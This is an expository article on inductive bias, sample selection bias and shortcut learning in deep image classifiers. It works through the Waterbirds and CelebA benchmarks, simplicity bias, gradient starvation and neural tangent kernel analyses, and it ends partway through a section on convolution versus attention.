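# Inductive Bias, Sample Selection Bias and the Reduction of Representation Bias in Deep Networks

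## What the two biases are

A deep neural network learns from labelled examples which properties of an input to use when it predicts a label. Two biases affect what it learns. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. In a deep network, it comes mainly from the architecture and the training procedure. *Sample selection bias* is a difference between the training data and the population they are meant to represent, which arises when the collection procedure is more likely to include some examples than others. Together, these biases can make a network rely on properties that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere, such as the background of a photograph.

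### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built what has become the standard image benchmark for this problem, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs from one collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Bird type and background divide the 4,795 training images into four *groups*, a group being the examples that share a label and a value of the background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the sizes:

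| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |

The first two rows are the majority groups, which follow the correlation between bird and background. The last two are the minority groups, which break that correlation and contain 240 images in total. The bird is the *core feature* because its relation to the label holds wherever the model is meant to work. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training data, and this rate is called its *predictivity*.

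Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on these pictures by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary training method. ERM adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. Every image counts equally in that average, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry just over 1% of the weight.

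The network's *encoder* turns an image into a vector of features, called the *representation*. Its *last layer* is a linear classifier that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of those features. The network can misclassify a waterbird in a forest because the encoder records too little about the bird, or because the last layer puts too much weight on the features that record the forest.

After training to convergence, the network classified essentially every training image correctly in all four groups. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, and its accuracy on the group where it did worst, called the *worst-group accuracy*, was 60.0%. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a network can easily overfit a handful of minority examples and still use the spurious feature for everything else,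 which helps explain the high training accuracy on the minority groups.

The same model can have an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, even though the test set pairs each type of bird equally often with land and water. Under this weighting, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still average 98.8%. A rule that used only the background would average 95% and get both minority groups entirely wrong. One of their ERM networks came close to this after a single pass through the training images, with an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

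The size of the gap varies with the details of training. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that the worst group for ERM was waterbirds on land, with 72.86% accuracy. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst group and 93.6% overall. They computed the overall figure without the training-set weights, so the two experiments' averages are not directly comparable. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which may account for a small part of the measured error.

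CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images, has the same problem in unedited photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM networks had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

### Shortcuts and environments

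A spurious feature becomes a *shortcut* when a model relies on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of failures under this term and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. Similarly, a pneumonia detector performed well on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

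Each hospital is an *environment*, a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution. Signs of disease in the lung help with diagnosis in every hospital, but the token helps only as long as the same hospitals keep the same rates of pneumonia. Waterbirds is not divided into environments, but if some of its pictures came from a coastal reserve and others from a zoo, the background would predict the bird well at the reserve and poorly at the zoo.

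Developers commonly split one pool of images at random into training and test sets. Testing this way does not reveal a shortcut, because the spurious correlation is equally strong in both sets. The Waterbirds test set does reveal it, because its makers combined birds and backgrounds in different proportions from those in the training set.

### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

Removing all of a network's preferences would not fix its preference for the background, because a learner with no preferences could not predict anything. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why with a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. There are 19 to the power 16 functions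 that agree with these observations, about 288 quintillion, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers. A learner that treats them all alike can therefore only guess, with a one-in-nineteen chance of being right.

Most people would answer 0, because the function "return the input" fits the observations. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits them, and it gives 9. The observations don't favour the first function over the second, so the preference comes from the person guessing. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems can't supply this preference from nothing, because generalising from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

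Machine learning has long used the word "bias" in this sense. Gordon and Desjardins, in a 1995 survey, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". An inductive bias need not rule anything out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses "soft inductive biases" for preferences that favour some solutions without entirely excluding the others, and this describes deep networks well. A ResNet-50 can learn to tell a gull from a woodpecker in a forest, but training it with ERM on the Waterbirds images does not reliably produce that solution.

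Geirhos and colleagues describe a case in which the inductive bias alone decides the outcome. They trained a simple network, with every unit connected to every pixel, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network relied on location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location was controlled for. A convolutional network trained on the same images would not have taken this shortcut, because it is designed to apply the same small filters all over the image.

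The first network favoured location because of its *availability*, which is how easily a given network can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Availability depends on both the feature and the network, so changing the architecture can alter it. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture, the loss function, the optimisation method and the training data. The definition given at the start leaves out the training data because the second bias enters through them.

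### Why more data does not remove a selection bias

Statisticians describe selection with a variable, usually written *s*, that equals 1 if an example enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) defines sample selection bias as a difference between training and testing in the probability of selection given the input. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often against land and water. To draw the training set from a population like that, a collector would have to be about 19 times as likely to keep a waterbird on water as a waterbird on land, and the reverse for landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues created the imbalance by editing images, but photographers who look for ducks at lakes and woodpeckers in woods could create a similar one without noticing.

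If the collector continues until the dataset is ten times as large, it will hold 47,950 images, 560 of them waterbirds on land. A network can learn more from 560 such examples than from 56. But the background still predicts the right label 95% of the time, so using it helps the network fit the training data as much as before. A rule based only on the background would also still score 95% on a test set from the same collector.

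Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, make this argument with handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own range of colours, trained a small network on the coloured digits and tested it on the original grey ones. When colour and digit were most strongly linked, accuracy on the grey digits dropped close to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on coloured test digits remained high. They attribute the failure to how the data was collected, not to a shortage of data, and think that more coloured digits would only make the network more likely to overfit to colour.

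Surveys can test this principle because official records sometimes reveal the true answer afterwards. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India during 2021 with the government's count. The larger, with a median of 25,000 responses, was off by 37% on average. The smaller, a designed survey with 2,700, was off by 14%. In the United States, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same pattern in a survey with about 250,000 responses a week. Estimating one percentage is far simpler than training a network, but in both cases a bigger sample only reflects more precisely what the collection procedure tends to deliver.

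At the extreme, selection removes the minority groups altogether. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds without its 240 minority images, and worst-group accuracy under ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. In that worst group, the network's answer matched the background about two times in three. More majority images could not have corrected this, because "judge by the bird" and "judge by the background" fit such images equally well, so only the inductive bias determines which rule the network learns.

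### Three uses of "representation bias"

The literature on these failures has no common vocabulary. Delzer and Bender describe research communities that pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own members. Even the word "bias" is ambiguous. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers and found persistent confusion between bias as uneven performance across groups and bias as dependence of the predictions on an attribute. An ERM model on Waterbirds shows both kinds. "Representation bias" has at least three published uses, which locate the bias in different things.

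Li and Vasconcelos define representation bias as a property of a dataset. A dataset is biased toward a representation if that representation makes it easy to solve, and their REPAIR method reweights the examples to reduce this bias. Waterbirds is biased toward any representation that captures the background. Many video datasets for recognising human actions are biased toward single frames, because a swimming pool in one frame is enough to identify the action.

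Suresh and Guttag (2019) use "representation bias" in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* to mean having too little data on part of a population. Their example is ImageNet, a large image collection with about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" on pictures from countries like Pakistan and India. Suresh and Guttag distinguish this from selection bias in the statistical sense, because it can occur even in a perfectly fair sample. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of such a sample, which may be too few examples for a model to serve the group well.

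The third use concerns the network's internal representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that networks encode some features much more strongly than others even after learning all of them equally well. In one case from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the representation and a hard one for around 5%, though the network predicted both perfectly on new data. Neither feature was spurious, and no group had too few examples.

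From here on, *representation bias* means a network's tendency to favor some features more than their value for the task warrants. This is closest to the third use, but it also covers cases where the tendency affects the predictions and does harm. The first use will be described as a dataset being "biased toward" a representation, and the second as a group being small or missing.

Applying the phrase "beyond what their value for the task warrants" requires a judgement about where the model will be used. Li and Vasconcelos remark that a bias toward some representation is not bad in itself, since recognising a scene may well depend on recognising the objects in it. Gulls spend much of their time near water, so a model used only on wild birds in their usual habitats could reasonably give the background some weight. The same weight would be a fault in a model that has to identify a gull on a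 rubbish tip.

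## Why training finds the easiest feature first

When several features could solve a task, a neural network usually learns the easiest one first and often keeps relying on it. This tendency is *simplicity bias*, an inductive bias toward simple functions and easily extracted features. Much of it comes from gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost all networks. Each step changes every weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight changes, so the network learns a feature faster when that feature lowers the loss faster.

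Researchers measure simplicity in several ways. *Position* (2026) reviews experiments in which networks first learned differences between the average inputs of each class, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and later more complex statistics. In other experiments, networks fitted slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The same review raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that nature and data collection happen to favour simple patterns. An artificial example helps separate the two explanations because it uses one number to control how often a feature is right and another to control how easy the feature is to use.

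### A linear example with two features

Suppose each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two input features. The core feature equals y. The spurious feature equals 3a, where a is y in 90% of examples (the majority) and −y in the rest (the minority). The spurious feature's predictivity is 90%, and the factor of 3 represents its greater availability.

A linear classifier multiplies the two inputs by weights w_c and w_s, adds the results to get a score, and predicts its sign. An example's *margin* is its score times its label, which is positive when the prediction is right. The margin is w_c + 3w_s for every majority example and w_c − 3w_s for every minority example. Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), an example's effect on the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin). This factor is one half at a margin of zero, close to 1 for a badly misclassified example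 and close to 0 for a confidently correct one.

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every example pulls with a force of one half. All of them pull the core weight upward, for an average of 0.5. On the spurious weight the majority pulls up and the minority pulls down, for an average of ½ × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2. The first step therefore gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2.4. With a learning rate of 1, the minority's margin becomes 0.5 − 3 × 1.2 = −3.1, so the classifier gets every minority example wrong, even though the core feature alone would get every example right. Further steps give these values:

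| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 3.5 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.37 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.0 | 0.37 | 12.1 | 9.9 |

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a general condition for this false start. If p is the majority's share of the data, the minority's loss rises at the beginning of training when the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength. In the linear example, strength is the square of a feature's scale, so the two sides are 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and 1. A spurious feature with a scale only 12% larger than the core feature's would also meet the condition. If the scales were equal, the condition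 would not be met, however large the majority.

Their proof treats the network as a linear function of its parameters and covers only the start of training, but they also measured a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. When they showed it the bird and the background from images of landbirds on land separately, its outputs for the background settled much sooner than its outputs for the bird.

In the linear example, later steps undo most of the damage. After the first step, a minority example contributes about 60 times as much to the gradient as a majority one, which drives the spurious weight down, and by the tenth step the classifier labels the minority examples correctly. If training went on forever, the classifier would stop using the spurious feature. On data like these, gradient descent gradually turns the weights toward those of the *maximum-margin* classifier, which has the smallest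 weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This requires w_c + 3w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 3w_s ≥ 1. Adding these gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0.

Training approaches this solution extremely slowly, because each example's pull on the weights fades exponentially as its margin grows. The spurious weight stops moving once the majority's upward pull balances the minority's downward pull. At large margins, this happens when the spurious term 3w_s is half the natural logarithm of 9, or about 1.1. After that, the spurious term becomes relatively less important only because the core weight keeps growing, which it does logarithmically with the number of steps. The spurious term is a tenth the size of the core term after 100,000 steps, and reaching a twentieth would take about 6 billion steps.

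The leftover spurious weight causes errors when the core feature is faint. For example, a minority image of a blurred bird might have a core input with only a tenth of its usual strength. After 1,000 steps, its core term is 0.64 and the opposing spurious term is 1.1, so the model misclassifies it. The maximum-margin classifier would get it right.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this kind of example and proved that the ratio of the spurious term to the core term shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Convergence is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger. To look for the same effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a spurious mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until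 these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged set depended more on the mark.

### Memorising the exceptions

With only two inputs, the classifier can get the minority right only by using the core feature, but real images contain many other details that can identify an individual picture. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 298 inputs of random noise to a similar example, raised the scale of the spurious feature to 10 and trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. The classifier got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on new data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

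The classifier had fit the roughly 900 majority examples using the spurious feature and the other 100 using the noise, since each of those has its own noise pattern. This combination can need smaller weights than the core feature, because an input ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight for the same margin. Puli and colleagues proved that if the minority is small enough, and there are enough noise inputs and a large enough spurious feature, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one. Longer training does not help then. The result holds even for a model with fewer weights than training examples, and it is consistent with the gap between training and test accuracy on the Waterbirds minority groups.

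### Digits joined to photographs

By 2020, many researchers thought simplicity bias helped neural networks generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how harmful it could be. They made 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

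Researchers trained four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, on images with a digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs had no effect on the networks' outputs, while replacing the digits randomly shuffled them. The networks had learned to use only the digit, although one of them, when trained on the photographs alone, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

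The digit was also slightly more predictive than the photograph, so this experiment does not show that ease alone decided the outcome. Shah and colleagues did show this in another experiment, using artificial data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs. One feature needed a single straight cut but gave the right label only 95% of the time. In each of the other features, the two classes alternated in seven bands, so the boundary needed six pieces, but the feature always gave the right label. Small networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy. With the simple feature included, they reached about 95%, and scrambling all the banded features did not change this. Even an extensive search over training settings did not help. In other tasks, more data might lead networks to use more complex features,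 as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

Later work showed that networks do use the harder feature when the easy one does not fully determine the label. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023), each digit appeared with two kinds of photograph, and the label depended on the photograph. The digit 1, for instance, appeared with cars and cats. The test images broke these pairings. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. When the photograph showed a dog, 99% of those predictions were "cat". The network used the digit to narrow the options to two, then picked the one that looked more like the photograph. It had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs, but it almost never predicted a label outside the digit's pair. Both studies used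 artificial pairings with a perfect or nearly perfect easy feature, which is more extreme than Waterbirds.

### Gradient starvation

Examples affect training less once the network classifies them well, which also explains why it may never learn a useful feature. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. When one feature is enough to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the network gets little further training signal from their other features.

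Suppose the linear example has no minority, so the spurious feature always agrees with the label. After one step, every margin is 5 and the average pull on the core weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. However long training continues, the core weight stays at a third of the spurious weight, so the core feature supplies only a tenth of each score.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation formally for very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear functions of their parameters. In this approximation, a feature is a fixed direction with a strength, and the trained network's response to each feature can be measured. One feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that in a two-class task with two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength, the stronger feature starves the weaker one.

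Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, changes the penalty in the training loss. Developers often add a penalty on large weights. Spectral decoupling replaces it with a penalty on large outputs, so that the loss for one example becomes

log(1 + e^(−yŷ)) + (λ/2)ŷ²,

where ŷ is the network's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the network can keep raising its confidence in examples that the easy feature already handles. With it, there is a single best margin, the same for every example. In the linear example with a 10% minority, the two groups can have equal margins only if the spurious weight is zero, so training converges to a classifier that uses the core feature alone. The penalty needs some minority examples to achieve this. Without them, it leaves the ratio of the weights at 1 to 3.

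Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

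The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour. On coloured images with the digit removed, its predictions followed colour as closely as those of the ordinary network, but were much less confident. When a digit was present, the digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour.

On CelebA, a variant of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains depended on careful tuning. The CelebA variant has four settings, and when Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for the coloured digits, they had access to the test environment, which a developer would not normally have.

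*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simplicity bias still has no known generic solution. It proposes training a network repeatedly. After each round, the method records the strongest directions in the weights. In later rounds, it removes the part of each gradient along those directions, which forces the network to learn something else. The method uncovered further features in one artificial case of extreme simplicity bias.

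### A proof for a network that learns its own features

The theory behind gradient starvation treats a network's features as fixed, but real networks learn their features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for a small network that learns its features in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so a linear classifier using only these two can do no better than guessing. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a small share q of the examples, the minority group. The remaining numbers are noise.

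The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers, estimating each gradient from a batch of newly drawn examples. The proof analyzes the weights over three phases of training.

The opening stretch lasts only on the order of √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. A hidden unit helps predict the label from the spurious feature if its incoming weight from that feature has the same sign as its outgoing weight. Many units start with mismatched signs because the initial weights are random, and the gradient pushes their incoming weights through zero until the signs match.

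Over roughly the next log log d/η steps, the spurious weights grow exponentially, and the part of each unit that responds to XOR grows by a similar percentage per step. But each step also adds a fixed amount to both, and the amount added to the XOR part is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of these steps, the network's prediction matches the spurious feature on nearly every input.

The third stretch takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have large positive margins, and minority examples have negative margins of about the same size. If γ is the average size of these margins, the growth rate of the XOR part includes a factor of e^(−γ), so the network learns the real rule more slowly as the shortcut makes the margins larger. This slowdown is a form of starvation in a network whose features can change.

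The spurious weights grow at a rate of roughly e^(−γ) − q, where q is the minority's share of the examples. The first term comes from the majority and the second from the minority, whose examples push the weights in the opposite direction at nearly full strength. The proof requires this rate to stay positive until γ reaches about log log d, where e^(−γ) equals 1/log d. For the proof to hold, q must therefore be much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer.

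Under this condition and some technical ones, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as d grows. The same kind of network could learn XOR in the same number of steps if the spurious feature were absent, so the failure comes from the shortcut.

The outcome can be different when the minority share q stays constant. The spurious weights stop growing once γ reaches ln((1 − q)/q), about 2.2 for a 10% minority, because the two groups then pull on them equally in opposite directions. The damping of the XOR part also stops increasing, and the XOR part can eventually catch up. In a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit, the XOR part grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/q). The rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so cutting the minority share tenfold makes learning the real rule about four times slower.

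Simulations with 100-number inputs were consistent with this account. When the minority share was large enough, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other units kept the spurious feature throughout training. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this evidence as preliminary and do not give a full proof for constant minority shares.

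Waterbirds has a constant minority share of 5%, so the theorem does not predict that a network trained on it will end with zero minority accuracy. The analysis of the first two stretches does hold for constant shares, and it describes behavior like that of the Waterbirds network that relied almost entirely on the background after one pass through the data. The shortcut's early dominance also matters for Just Train Twice, which looks for minority examples among the errors of a briefly trained model.

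The theorem covers only two-layer networks, inputs made of +1s and −1s, and one core feature competing with one spurious feature. It also assumes that each training example is used only once, so it doesn't cover the memorised exceptions that Puli and colleagues analysed.

### A different optimiser can change the order

Whether a network learns the strongest feature first depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales each update so that all its directions have about the same size. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, in order of strength, while a simplified Muon learns them all together at the same speed.

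They then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position revealed the label. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer, and the one trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the result reversed, and Muon gave better accuracy on digits without the pixel. Learning the strongest feature first thus protects a network when the core feature is stronger than the spurious one, but harms it when the spurious feature is stronger.

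## How architecture and training settings change which features are easy

When two features both predict the label perfectly, a brighter pixel or a different optimiser can change which one a network uses. To explain such changes, researchers need to vary how easy a feature is while holding constant how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the feature strengths in the theory of gradient starvation combine ease and predictiveness. They created artificial datasets in which each can be varied separately.

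### Two features with separate controls

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, where μ can differ between the features. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so its predictivity is

ρ = P(y = sign(z)) = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.

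Availability has no such formula, so Hermann and colleagues tested two properties that might affect it. *Amplification* multiplies a feature by a factor α, which stands for a feature that is larger or appears in many places. *Nesting* passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network, so a learner has to undo those layers to recover it. With amplification alone, the input is a list of 100 numbers,

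x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions.

Some use of the shortcut can be justified, because even the less predictive feature carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier. They gave both a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and computed

reliance = (2/n) (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|),

where n is 900 and ŷ is the prediction, coded as 1 or 0. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier gives it about 40% of the core feature's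 weight.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks with eight hidden layers relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, with a shortcut bias of 0.53 in one example. Nesting the core feature more deeply also increased reliance on the shortcut.

On a dataset where the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity showed little bias, but adding ReLU or tanh units made them biased. The linear result makes sense because these networks were trained with squared error, and a linear network can cancel a 64-fold increase in an input by dividing the corresponding weight by 64.

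The same effect appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues used z_s to set the colour of a circle and z_c to set the colour of a square, then varied the circle's area. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle was four times its original size, the network over-relied on it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects do, which may be one reason networks often use them as shortcuts.

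Tests on Waterbirds support this explanation. Hermann and colleagues resampled the images so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied the background's predictivity. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more steeply than an optimal classifier's would. Networks relied more on the birds when the birds were enlarged, or when the background was blurred, noisy, stripped of colour or missing patches. These changes did not affect the background's predictivity, so they must have acted through its availability.

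### The kernel account

The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight. If two forest photographs have a large kernel value, learning the label of one strongly affects the prediction for the other. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training, so it determines the whole course of learning.

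To work out that course, researchers split the kernel into *eigenfunctions*. An eigenfunction φ assigns a number to every input in such a way that

λφ(x) = E[K(x, x′) φ(x′)],

where the average is over inputs x′ from the training distribution and λ is a constant called the eigenvalue. A wide network trained with squared error learns each of these patterns independently. After time t, the remaining error along a pattern has shrunk by a factor of e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time.

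Hermann and colleagues used this tool to study two-layer networks. They proved that a ReLU network's output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. If the features are equally predictive, this is the more amplified one. A shortcut with 85% predictivity would need 1.24 times the amplification of a core feature with 90% predictivity to outweigh it, and a shortcut with 60% would need about 5 times. The proof uses a quadratic approximation to the kernel and assumes that examples of the same class are almost identical. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. They found no such difference in a linear network.

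Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object that examples in real datasets vary too much for this assumption. They model the training data as clusters, such as a large one for waterbirds on water and a small one for waterbirds on land. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, all at distance m from the origin. If cluster k holds a share π_k of the data and the variance within clusters is V, a linear network has an eigenvalue of V + π_k m² for that cluster's direction. After training with squared error, its output at the cluster's centre is

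π_k m² / (V + π_k m²)

times the label, where a perfect output would be 1 times the label.

In an example where m is 1 and V is 0.1, each of two labels has a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5%. The eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the majority direction 4.6 times as fast as the minority direction. At the end of training, the output size is 0.83 for the majority and only 0.20 for the minority. If V were 0.001, these would be 0.998 and 0.96. The variation within clusters therefore keeps the majority's features dominant after training.

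The best linear predictor for the training data also favours the majority's features, so a score that subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance on a feature could miss this preference. The preference is still harmful wherever the minority matters. It also limits spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. That penalty removed the spurious weight in the linear example, where examples in the same group were identical. But Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which can still favour the majority's features.

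They also turned the kernel into a measure of availability that works on real images. If g is a list of +1s and −1s that labels the training images according to some feature, its availability is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

which is large when g lines up with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA had higher availability than the true labels. However, Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so this was not a forecast made in advance. A simpler experiment used digits with a small patch in the corner. As the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels wide, its availability in a two-layer ReLU network increased.

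### What convolution builds in and attention has to learn

Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small neighbourhood of pixels (locality), and the layer applies the same weights at every position (weight sharing). A *vision transformer* instead cuts an image into patches, and its *attention heads* compute how much information each patch takes from every other patch. The transformer also uses the same weights for all patches, but it has to learn from data whether to take information from nearby patches.

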